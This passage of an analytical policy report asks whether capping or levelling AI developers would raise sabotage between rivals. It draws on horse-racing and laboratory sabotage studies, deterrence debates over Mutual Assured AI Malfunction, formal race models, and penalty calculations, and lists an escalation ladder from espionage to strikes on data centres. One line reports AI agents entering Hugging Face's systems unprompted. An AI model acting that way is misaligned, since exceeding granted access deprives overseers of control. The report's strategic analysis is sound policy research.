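Handicaps differ from other races in more than the weights the horses carry, so Brown and Chowdhury controlled for the type and class of race, its length, the prize money, the number of runners, and each horse's age and betting odds. With these controls, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.57 times as high in handicaps as in other races. Because guilty verdicts are rare, that means about 57 per cent more of them per runner.

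The difference might arise only because rougher jockeys ride in more handicaps. To check, Brown and Chowdhury compared the same jockeys across both kinds of race, which they could do because 61 per cent had ridden in both. The difference shrank but didn't disappear, and their estimate implies an odds ratio of about 1.47.

They also tested whether closeness itself was responsible. They expected a race to be closer when the bookmaker's odds implied more similar chances of winning for each horse. Guilty verdicts were more common in close races, among both handicaps and ordinary races. The result for ordinary races is probably the best evidence for the theory, because nobody had added weights to make those races close.

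Allowing for closeness, however, lowers the estimated effect of a handicap by only about a quarter, to an odds ratio of 1.39, whereas in the contest model the whole effect comes from closeness. Betting odds measure closeness imperfectly, so its true share may be larger, but something else about handicaps may also lead to more guilty verdicts.

Jockeys on horses with a good chance of winning were more likely to offend. Brown and Chowdhury estimate that the odds of a guilty verdict were about 1.7 times as high for a horse with a 30 per cent chance of winning as for one with a 10 per cent chance. Underdogs seem to do more of the sabotage in football and judo, but those contests have only two sides. In a field of nine or ten horses, an outsider that impedes one rival still has to beat all the others.

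Interference also helped the jockeys who committed it. Guilty jockeys finished 1.43 places higher, on average, than the betting had predicted, and their odds of winning were 2.95 times those of innocent jockeys with the same prospects. Their victims did worse than expected. Stewards usually suspend the offender from later meetings and leave the finishing order unchanged, so a jockey who wins by interfering normally keeps the win. These figures may overstate the benefit, because a horse that is running unexpectedly well has to pass more rivals and so has more chances to bump into them.

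### Did the jockeys mean it?

Brown and Chowdhury point out that stewards may watch handicaps more closely, perhaps because they expect trouble there. The data can't rule this out. For this to explain the whole difference between 0.46 and 0.68 per cent, stewards would have to catch about one and a half times as large a share of offences in handicaps as in ordinary races. If they caught 60 per cent in ordinary races, for example, they would have to catch 89 per cent in handicaps. That seems a lot, but closer watching could easily account for part of the difference.

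Intent may be a bigger problem, because sabotage is deliberate. In the case that Brown and Chowdhury present as typical, the stewards suspended the winning jockey for two days for careless riding, because he let his horse drift to the right. A careless drift is more likely to hit another horse when the field is bunched, as it tends to be in an even race. So some of the extra "sabotage" in handicaps could be careless riding.

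Brown and Chowdhury say that interference ruled accidental was only slightly more common in handicap races. If crowding or more vigilant stewards fully explained the rise in offences, accidents should have risen about as much. Brown and Chowdhury give no figures for accidents, so this check is rough, but it suggests that at least some jockeys were choosing to take more risks at their rivals' expense.

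Rosenberg, in *Competition*, reports a similar pattern for British racing in 2019, with more interference in handicaps and offenders gaining 0.863 places on average. Only an abstract from Bar-Ilan University appears to be public, so the study deserves much less weight. It also covers the same sport, so it probably shares the problems with stewards and crowding. Rosenberg also reports that the top 5 per cent of jockeys were involved in 4.4 times as many cases as the average jockey, though they may just ride more often.

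### A levelling rule in the laboratory

*The Lifecycle of Affirmative Action Policies and Its Effect on Effort*, a working paper by Chowdhury, Danilov and Kocher (2023), describes an experiment at the University of Cologne with 192 students, mostly in their twenties. Their task was to do as many simple sums as they could in two minutes. After eight practice rounds, in which each correct answer earned money, the experimenters paired the strongest students with the weakest. The 72 pairs then competed for 16 rounds. The winner of a round stood to receive €8.55 and the loser €1.05.

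Students could sabotage their opponent by clicking a button that blacked out the opponent's screen for nine seconds. Each click used up three seconds of the saboteur's own time. Nobody punished sabotage, but each student had only one opponent, so the victim always knew who was responsible.

The levelling rule was either a head start, which added 12 points to the weaker student's score in every round, or a handicap, which took 12 points off the stronger student's. The two are arithmetically the same, and either one raised the weaker student's chance of winning from about 3 per cent to between 22 and 32 per cent. Half the pairs played eight rounds without a rule and then eight with one, and the other half did the reverse.

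The table gives the average number of seconds of blackout that a student imposed for each minute of working time.

| Rule in force | Rounds 1 to 8 | Rounds 9 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| Head start | 11.4 | 17.6 |
| Handicap | 6.4 | 21.1 |

In the first eight rounds, the top row has the highest figures, although contest theory predicts that it will have the lowest. Pairs who began under a handicap sabotaged a third as much as pairs who began with no rule. The head start also reduced sabotage, but the evidence for this is weaker and comes mainly from the stronger students.

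Among pairs who started without a rule and were then given one, sabotage didn't change significantly overall. But when the new rule was a handicap, the weaker students sabotaged more. Their average rose by 11.2 seconds, from about 15 to 26, even though the rule was meant to help them. The stronger students, who lost the points, showed no significant increase. When the new rule was a head start, the stronger students sabotaged less.

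Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that head starts and handicaps did not differ systematically in their effects overall, but they call the handicap less desirable when it begins partway through. Only 18 pairs went through that change, and the paper makes many comparisons, so the result could be a fluke. It still deserves some attention because a cap on AI developers would also begin partway through a race and would mostly weaken the leader.

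Sabotage rose when an equalising rule ended. After a head start ended, the weaker students sabotaged for 7.2 seconds longer, and their stronger opponents for 12.9 seconds longer. The increases after a handicap ended were smaller and less certain. Pairs whose rule had ended averaged 17.2 seconds of sabotage, slightly less than the 19.6 seconds of pairs who had started without a rule, so sabotage may have returned to its usual level rather than risen in a backlash.

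The theory was no better at predicting productive effort. It predicts that both sides will try harder in a more even contest, but after an equalising rule was introduced, the stronger students answered three to five fewer questions a minute.

Retaliation probably explains some of the sabotage. Students who suffered one more second of sabotage in a round imposed about 0.6 seconds more in the next. If that was all retaliation, one extra second would eventually lead to 2.5 seconds in total, including the first (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …). The true figure is probably lower, because some pairs may have been hostile from the start.

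### How many attacks does it take to win?

The blackout button was powerful, which may explain why levelling reduced sabotage. In practice, the stronger students got about 26.6 sums right in two minutes and the weaker ones 13.2. A nine-second blackout therefore cost a strong student about 2 correct answers, while the three-second penalty cost a weak one about 0.33. If only the weak student attacks, and does so k times, the scores are roughly

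strong student: 26.6 − 2k

weak student: 13.2 − 0.33k

Without a rule, the weak student needed nine attacks to get ahead, and each round had time for only ten. Taking 12 points off the strong student's score reduced the number of attacks needed to one.

The theory may have been right that each attack counts for more in a close contest. But it assumes that people keep attacking until one more attack isn't worth it, and these students may have stopped once they had done enough to win. The head start results fit this explanation, because pairs who began under that rule sabotaged in about as many rounds as pairs with no rule, but only a little over half as heavily in those rounds. The fall in sabotage under the handicap fits less well, because students there also sabotaged in fewer rounds. The calculation also leaves out luck and the strong student's own attacks.

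Something similar could happen with AI developers. If Birch is years behind Alder, spoiling one training run won't help it much, and it would have to do something drastic, such as disabling Alder's main data centre. If a cap brings the two within a few weeks of each other, one spoiled run might be enough. The cap would then make small attacks more tempting and large ones less necessary.

### Quotas change who gets attacked

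Quotas level a contest by reserving some of the prizes. In *Gender Quotas, Competitions, and Peer Review*, Leibbrandt, Wang and Foo (2015) tested a quota on 100 women and 100 men at Monash University in Australia. Groups of two women and two men added up numbers for five minutes, and the best two in each group won. Under the quota, at least one winner had to be a woman.

The participants then marked each other's answers. They could understate a rival's score at no cost to themselves, and nobody could detect it. They didn't know who their rivals were, but the women's answer sheets were pink and the men's were blue.

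Without a quota, participants under-reported men's scores more than women's. With a quota, they under-reported women's scores by more than six times as much as men's. This gap arose because women sabotaged other women more than they sabotaged men, while men sabotaged both equally.

The prizes explain this better than resentment does. The quota guaranteed a place to the better of the two women, so each woman could win by beating one person. A man still had to beat the other man and whichever woman didn't get the guaranteed place. Sabotage is more worthwhile with fewer rivals, and the quota left each woman with one main rival.

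Chowdhury and colleagues describe two other experiments in which contestants acted against different targets. Petters and Schröder (2020) report that a quota led disadvantaged contestants to sabotage advantaged ones more. Fallucchi and Quercia (2018) reserved part of the reward for one group, and contestants retaliated against the experimenter who had set the rule.

| Experiment | Rule | Who attacked more | Target |
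|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Handicap added partway through | Weaker students | Stronger students |
| Leibbrandt and colleagues | Quota for women | Women | Other women |
| Petters and Schröder | Quota | Disadvantaged contestants | Advantaged contestants |
| Fallucchi and Quercia | Share of the reward reserved | Contestants | The experimenter |

In the first three experiments, the extra attacks came from the people the rule was meant to help. If AI developers behaved the same way, Birch would be a bigger worry than a resentful Alder. The last experiment suggests that developers might direct some of their hostility at the regulator, perhaps by reporting falsely or refusing to cooperate.

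Other evidence on quotas is mixed, as Chowdhury and colleagues say in their 2023 survey of levelling rules. They cite an experiment by Maggian and Montinari (2017) in which gender quotas had no significant effect on unethical behaviour, but also research by Girard that found more attempted murders of lower-caste representatives in India after electoral quotas were introduced. They also cite a study by Iyer and colleagues that found more crimes against women after more women entered local government, though women may have become more willing to report crimes. Violence of this kind also differs greatly from a contestant's efforts to win a prize.

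Even when a quota clearly causes hostility, the motive can be hard to identify. *The Backlash of Gender Quotas*, which reports a new experiment, notes that earlier harm may have reflected either retaliation or rational doubts about the people a quota brings in.

### Why do the results differ?

Proximity probably accounts for some of the difference between racing and the laboratory. Evenly matched horses run close together, so jockeys have more opportunities to interfere, by accident or on purpose. In Cologne, the button worked equally well however far apart the scores were. This part of the racing result shouldn't carry over to AI, because an improvement in Birch's model doesn't make Alder's data centre easier to reach.

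In Cologne, a handicap had opposite effects on weaker students depending on whether they started with it or got it later, so experience of an earlier rule mattered there. But experience doesn't explain the racing result. Handicaps had been part of British racing for centuries, and most of the jockeys rode in them regularly. If people sabotage less under a levelling rule they are used to, there should have been less interference in handicaps, but there was more.

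*Perceived Fairness and Consequences of Affirmative Action Policies* (Schildberg-Hörisch, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found less retaliation against winners under rules that people considered fairer. People thought it fairest to favour those who had suffered discrimination, followed by those who had been given less time to work. They thought favouring less productive people was no fairer than having no rule.

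This may explain why different quotas provoke different reactions, but it doesn't fit the Cologne results well. If the handicap seemed unfair, it should have angered the stronger students, but the weaker students sabotaged more. The experimenters speculate, without testing it, that the handicap made sabotage look acceptable because whoever set the rules was in effect already sabotaging the stronger side.

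A developer that is behind because its methods are poor resembles the less productive person, whom people saw little reason to help. One held back by export controls is more like the person who had less time to work. A Chinese company might therefore think a cap on American rivals is fair, while those rivals might not. A cap with a convincing safety justification might seem fair to both, but none of these experiments included a rule that protected everyone from a shared danger.

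### Can AI developers reach each other?

Brown and Chowdhury exempt innovation tournaments, where players can't get at their rivals, but this exemption probably doesn't cover AI developers. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to, and if ByteDance's allegations against its intern are true, an insider can cause a lot of disruption. A leading developer may guard its training runs better than Hugging Face guarded its systems, but it would be rash to assume that rivals can't get in.

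Access can also be partial. In the earlier worked example, where each unit of sabotage did half a unit of damage, narrowing the gap from 1 to 0 added 0.039 units to the damage each company suffered. If better security halves the damage from each unit of sabotage, the companies also sabotage each other less, and the same narrowing adds only 0.010 units. Imperfect security could therefore remove most of the extra harm from a cap, if companies respond to incentives as the model assumes.

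Security can't stop rivals from using the rules to damage each other. Suppose a regulator can halt a company's training if its safety work falls short. Birch can then delay Alder by reporting a problem, real or not, without access to Alder's computers. This would be a little like the Monash experiment, where rivals marked each other's work. An independent evaluator would be much harder to mislead than a system in which the companies judged one another.

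### What would a cap on AI developers do?

These studies changed the weight a horse carried, the points in a score or the number of reserved prizes. None capped how hard contestants could try, so neither the racing data nor the Cologne experiment can show whether a ceiling on compute would shift effort from training to attacks. In their survey, Chowdhury and colleagues found very little laboratory or field research on caps of any kind. The main exception they describe, by Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2018), limited how much two unequal players could bid, but its results concern effort, not sabotage.

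The penalties are also very different. Jockeys risked a short suspension and the students risked nothing, but a company that sabotaged a competitor could face criminal charges, lawsuits and the loss of its customers. Those risks would probably deter many attacks that these contestants would have considered worthwhile. States have less to fear from courts, so the racing and laboratory results may be a slightly better guide to how states would behave, although a state also has to consider military retaliation.

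The students in Cologne also knew each other's scores for certain after every round, whereas developers often have to guess how far ahead a rival is. If a cap narrowed the gap without Birch realising, Birch's incentive to attack wouldn't change until it found out.

The evidence gives some reason to expect more sabotage under a cap, mainly because of the close ordinary races and the weaker students' reaction to a new handicap. It gives almost no basis for estimating how much more. If the odds ratio of 1.57 from racing applied to AI developers, a 2 per cent chance of Birch attacking Alder in a given year would rise to 3.1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance would rise to 28 per cent. The increase would probably be smaller between American developers that are already close, since a cap would level them less than the weights levelled the horses.

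## When does falling behind give a rival reason to attack?

Contest theory and the British racing data suggest that rivals are less tempted to sabotage each other when one is far ahead. But many people who write about AI and war worry that a country might attack because it is losing the race and expects to be powerless once the leader wins. If they are right, a cap that kept rivals close could prevent some attacks, including the most destructive ones.

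In September 2026, the technology press covered a report by Jacob Stokes on what the United States should do if China is first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes suggests sabotage through infiltration or cyberattack, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option.

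### A promise the leader can't keep

A preventive attack is one a country makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger or out of reach later. War is wasteful, so in principle there should be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that they may not reach it because the side gaining strength can't credibly promise not to use that strength later. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

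Suppose Alder and Birch are now states, and they disagree over something worth 100 a year for ten years. If Birch attacks this year, it has an even chance of winning the whole 1,000, and each side loses 100 by fighting. Each can therefore expect 400 from a war, so both would prefer a deal that gave Birch 450 and Alder 550.

But Alder is about to make a breakthrough that will cut Birch's chance of winning a war to 10 per cent from next year. A war over the remaining 900 would then bring Birch an expected 90 and cost it 100, so Birch could no longer threaten one, and Alder would have no reason to keep paying. Alder can hand over at most this year's 100 before the breakthrough. Birch attacks because that is less than the 400 it expects from a war now.

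A slower decline might not lead to war. If Birch's chance fell only to 45 per cent and stayed there, it could still expect 305 from a war next year, so Alder would have to keep offering at least that much. With this year's 100, Birch could get 405 without fighting, slightly more than from attacking now. If its chance had been 10 per cent all along, it would never have had a reason to attack. In this account, a large and sudden fall in strength provokes the attack, rather than weakness itself.

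Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what might push states towards a preventive attack over AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has as its main finding, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Rapid change and a lasting lead are also the conditions that make a deal hard in the example.

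All of these conditions concern what leaders believe. Import AI describes a dilemma: explaining to governments how powerful AI could become might also make them more willing to attack. Such warnings could win support for a cap, but they could also frighten a rival that doubts the cap will hold.

Companies under one legal system have an easier alternative to attacking each other. Birch's owners could sell the company to Alder or sign a contract for a share of Alder's future profits, and a court would enforce either deal. Antitrust law might block some of these deals, but preventive attack still seems mainly a danger between states.

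The commitment problem can also affect the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases, the side considering an attack was ahead and feared that its rival would catch up. The same is true of Stuxnet, if the press was right to blame the United States and Israel. A cap that let a follower catch up would put the leader in a similar position.

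### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the fears of states that have fallen behind. It argues that a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and might then be able to dominate its rivals. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they disable the project without waiting to find out which will happen.

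How much a rival has to fear depends on whether superintelligence can overcome nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others, perhaps by using a cyberweapon to destroy their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation, for example by locating every submarine or shooting down every missile.

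The ladder of attacks mentioned earlier has five steps:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
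| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

A state would find it very hard to protect its project from all of these. It could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site while it was being built.

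*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this vulnerability creates stability, because states that expect their rivals to wreck any bid for dominance have little reason to make one. It also argues that this deterrence requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations, and that it could delay superintelligence. MAIM would then work a little like a cap that rivals enforce by threatening each other. If the threats worked, there would be few attacks beyond espionage.

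Keeping the threat of sabotage from causing a war would still take some effort. Governments would have to explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistook the sabotage of a training run for the start of an invasion. They would build data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberweapons so that they didn't need bombs. They would also have to keep smuggled chips away from extremists and reckless governments, whom the threat might not deter.

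Inspections could help states distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. States might also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose that the standoff should last for decades.

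### Would a state carry out the threat?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, raises objections to the proposal. Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doesn't find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

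But an attacker might not need to hit hundreds of targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that most of the computing power for AI is in large data centres. Disabling the biggest few could delay a frontier project considerably. Ukraine has already disabled large Russian data centres, but the two countries were at war. A strike on the American or Chinese mainland would probably start a war. The objection is much weaker against covert sabotage, which is easier to carry out but may cause only a short delay.

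Fearon also doubts the motive. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation. The country would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons in an attack it could never rehearse, or build a nearly perfect defence. The enemy could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's country in advance.

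Fearon uses the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons still make it fairly safe from invasion. A nuclear-armed laggard could therefore survive even if the leading country's economy became vastly larger. Fearon concludes that decisive new weapons and a sudden shift in world power are too unlikely to justify pre-emptive attacks. His argument is fairly convincing about invasion, but less so about cyberattacks or economic pressure, which nuclear weapons are much worse at deterring. In the same volume, Mueller adds that a leader could order a preventive attack because they are mistaken about what AGI can do.

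A state willing to attack would still have to know when to do it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM assumes. Mazarr adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Suppose one project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged projects would be real bids, so a government that attacked every flagged project would hit a harmless one more than twice as often as a dangerous one.

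Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives may be the greatest danger, and that a faster, more open race could therefore be safer. A cap would lengthen this period, though inspections could make it less uncertain. Brundage disagrees about speed, because racing encourages developers to neglect safety and security.

A rival would also find it difficult to time an attack. According to Mazarr, a country that reaches superintelligence before being attacked could block an attack, so the threat might encourage it to hurry. But a rival that attacks early would start a war over something that might never happen. In Stokes's scenario, China gets AGI first. If AGI gives China a decisive advantage, an American attack may come too late, and if it doesn't, the United States has less reason to attack.

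Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to affect some fields well before others. If so, the laggard would lose ground slowly, which in Fearon's framework leaves more room for a deal. Mazarr also thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government currently sees a decisive moment approaching. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts consider applying AI as important as building the best model. These views could change quickly if either side made a surprising advance.

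According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply on AI Frontiers, Wildeford and Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that powerful states have enough foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. The reply says that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake. It also rejects the charge from Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war.

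The reply is persuasive that states would prepare for sabotage, since they do prepare attacks they hope never to use. But it doesn't show that a president would order one and risk nuclear war. Calling sabotage self-defence doesn't solve much either, because the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

Some of the critics would instead make AI projects harder to attack. Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while they improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make their systems tougher. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, and say their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr argues that MAIM, which depends on a constant threat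 to strike first, gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless.

### Small attacks and disabling attacks

The critics' objections imply that MAIM must rely either on small attacks, which a state could most easily get away with, or on attacks large enough to stop a leader, which are so dangerous that the threat is hard to believe. The size of the attack also explains why contest theory and the theory of preventive attack differ on how the gap between leader and rival affects the rival's reason to attack.

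The following illustration was made for this report and is not a result from the literature. It uses the earlier formula for winning the contest, with the same bell-curve luck, and holds both rivals' productive effort fixed. If only Birch attacks, it gains

G(αs − Δ) − G(−Δ)

where αs is the damage to Alder's output and Δ is Alder's lead. If only Alder attacks, it gains

G(Δ + αs) − G(Δ)

A small attack does 0.5 units of damage, perhaps by spoiling part of a training run. A disabling attack does 3 units, perhaps by wrecking the main data centres. The table shows how much each would add to the attacker's chance of winning.

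| Gap Δ | Birch, small attack | Birch, disabling attack | Alder, small attack | Alder, disabling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A small attack is nearly useless to Birch when it trails by 2, because Alder is still well ahead afterwards. The marginal condition behind contest theory rests on the same reasoning. A disabling attack, however, turns Birch's deficit of 2 into a lead of 1 and raises its chance of winning from 2 per cent to 84 per cent. If the companies had started level, Birch would have had less to gain, because its chance of winning would already have been 50 per cent.

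In this model, closing the whole gap weakens Birch's motive to attack only if the attack would have put Birch ahead before the gap closed. If the attack is smaller than the gap, equalising makes it more tempting.

A rule that closes only half the gap may not weaken the trailing developer's motive to attack. Birch gains 0.82 from a disabling attack whether it trails by 2 or by 1. Alder's gain from disabling Birch rises from 0.02 to 0.16 as its lead shrinks from 2 to 1, and reaches 0.50 when the two are level, because Alder loses the lead that made an attack unnecessary.

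### When is a disabling attack worth the cost?

Whether either developer would act on these motives depends on how much it would lose by attacking. Suppose a disabling attack would cause the attacker losses worth 60 per cent of the prize, including expected losses from retaliation. Birch would attack if it trailed by 1 or 2, but neither would attack if they were level, so full equalisation would prevent the attack. If the losses were only 30 per cent, Birch would still attack when behind, but both would have a reason to attack if they were level.

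At that lower cost, each of two equal rivals is better off attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. If only one attacks, the other is almost certain to lose. If both attack, the damage cancels out, so each still has an even chance of winning, but both have borne the cost of attacking.

Fear can also lead a developer that is ahead to attack when it otherwise has no wish to. At a gap of 2, Alder gains only 0.02 by disabling a peaceful Birch. But if Alder expects Birch to launch a disabling attack, striking Birch equally hard raises Alder's chance of winning from 16 to 98 per cent. Mazarr's worry about a hair-trigger balance seems justified, because a false report that Birch was about to attack could give Alder its main reason to strike.

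Between nuclear powers, a physical attack could easily lose the attacker more than the whole prize is worth, and then the gap would make no difference. The greater danger from equalising is a cyberattack that could disable a rival with little loss to the attacker and no obvious culprit. Better security would reduce that danger. If it cut the damage an attack does from 3 units to 0.5, Birch's gain from attacking at a gap of 2 would fall from 0.82 to 0.04, and even full equalisation would raise it only to 0.19.

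This supports Mazarr's preference for resilience. But once Alder's project is safe from sabotage, Birch can no longer stop Alder from making a bid for dominance, a drawback that *Superintelligence Strategy* would probably stress.

The table describes a single moment, so it leaves out the urgency that drives preventive attack. Suppose Alder leads by 2 this year and Birch expects the gap to be 4 next year. Birch's gain from a disabling attack will fall from 0.82 to 0.16, so this year is its best chance. If Birch instead expects the gap to stay at 2, it loses little by waiting and may find the attack unnecessary.

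A cap could therefore make an attack less urgent by stopping the gap from growing. If it did so without closing the gap, it would also avoid giving Alder a stronger reason to attack. Of the rules described earlier, the equal percentage cut comes closest to doing this, while a low fixed ceiling would close the gap. Either rule would work only if Birch believed Alder was complying.

### Formal models of the AI race

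Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar trap in a model of the United States and China. In its simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. But adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI.

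RAND's summary doesn't define "sabotage". Pre-emptive strikes are a separate addition to the model, so sabotage in the simplest version is probably milder than a strike, perhaps closer to undermining a rival's progress through policy than to wrecking its data centres. The summary also gives no result for how the gap between the countries affects sabotage.

Other models describe a race without attacks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety, and exactly one of them will succeed. Both tend to accelerate if the benefit of being first outweighs the risks of accelerating. If the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

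*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines the gap more closely, using a model in which two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, with terrible results for both states. The model measures the harm from that disaster on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

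The states end up in one of four situations, depending on the gap between them and how bad a disaster would be. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. Neither state can attack the other, so "Preemption" here means racing to get there first.

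The next table applies the model's formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). In the right-hand column, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of disaster | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
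| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the model, the effect of the gap between the states depends on how bad they think a disaster would be. If they rate the harm at 3, equalising them would make a joint pause possible, where otherwise the laggard would race while the leader paused. If they rate it at 5, both would pause with the gap in place, but after equalising they might race if they didn't trust each other. A laggard in the model can only race or pause, but a real one that couldn't race any faster might consider sabotage instead.

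*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also uses "preemption" to mean acting first, in this case by deploying AGI before a rival does. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Success brings the first country a prize V, and failure costs each country D. If the second country gets nothing from a success, the payoffs are

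first country: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second country: −(1 − π)D

Because (1 − π)D appears in both lines, it doesn't affect which position is better. A country would rather be first whenever πV exceeds I, however bad the disaster is. If I is 10 and π is 0.5, it will deploy once V passes 20. If D is 100, deployment doesn't break even until V reaches 120. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", since countries deploy there even though they expect a net loss. Raising D to 1,000 moves the break-even point to 1,020 but leaves the deployment point at 20.

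A country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's will deploy even sooner. If it believes its own chance of success is 50 per cent and its rival's is 45 per cent, then with D at 100 the deployment point falls from 20 to 10.

The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can avoid disaster by not striking first, so a larger D makes it more cautious. In the AI race, waiting gives no such protection, because the rival may deploy anyway.

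The model doesn't include sabotage, but a shared danger is a motive for it, as in the earlier contest example. If Birch could reliably stop Alder from deploying, it would avoid an expected loss of (1 − π)D. With π at 0.5, that loss is 50 when D is 100 and 500 when D is 1,000. So a shared danger too weak to stop either country from racing could still give each a strong reason to attack the other. If a cap gave safety research enough time to raise π to 0.9, the expected loss when D is 100 would fall from 50 to 10, however far behind Birch was.

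## How do detection and attribution change the incentive to sabotage?

The earlier contest calculations left out punishment, so Alder and Birch in the worked example stop adding sabotage only because each further unit costs more to carry out. A real saboteur must also consider that its victim may find out, and a large enough penalty could cancel the extra incentive that a cap creates.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

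Let q be the chance that the victim detects the attack and proves who was responsible, and let F be the punishment for each unit of sabotage. Each company now adds sabotage until

α·g(Δ)·v = marginal cost of sabotage + q·F

With the earlier figures, and with q·F as a fraction of the prize, this gives s = 0.5·g(Δ) − q·F. When there is no penalty, closing the gap from 1 to 0 raises each company's sabotage from 0.121 to 0.199. To keep it at 0.121, q·F has to be 0.078, which is $47 million per unit of sabotage when the prize is $600 million. At 0.121 units, each company's expected penalty is $5.7 million. The fine itself has to be larger than that, because most saboteurs may never pay it.

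| Chance of proof | Fine needed for 0.121 units of sabotage |
|---|---|
| 50% | $11 million |
| 10% | $57 million |
| 2% | $285 million |

A large company could pay any of these fines. But if the prize and all the costs were a hundred times larger, as they might be for the most capable AI systems, the last fine would be $28.5 billion.

The penalty also has to increase when the cap takes effect, because a constant penalty reduces sabotage by the same amount at both gaps. If q·F is always 0.1, closing the gap still adds 0.078 units of sabotage, raising it from 0.021 to 0.099. That is an almost fivefold increase, compared with an increase of about two-thirds without the penalty. A record of little sabotage before a cap therefore doesn't mean that the cap will have little effect.

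A flat fine is the same however much sabotage a company does, so it affects only the decision whether to do any. After the cost of the attack, sabotage is worth at most about $5 million to either company at a gap of 1, and about $12 million at a gap of 0. The first example in this discussion had a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million penalty, or $10 million on average, which would stop sabotage at a gap of 1 but not at a gap of 0. Two developers that had never attacked each other might therefore start after a cap, even though the law on sabotage hadn't changed. With the same 10 per cent chance, a fine of $120 million would be enough at either gap.

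### What companies and states have to fear

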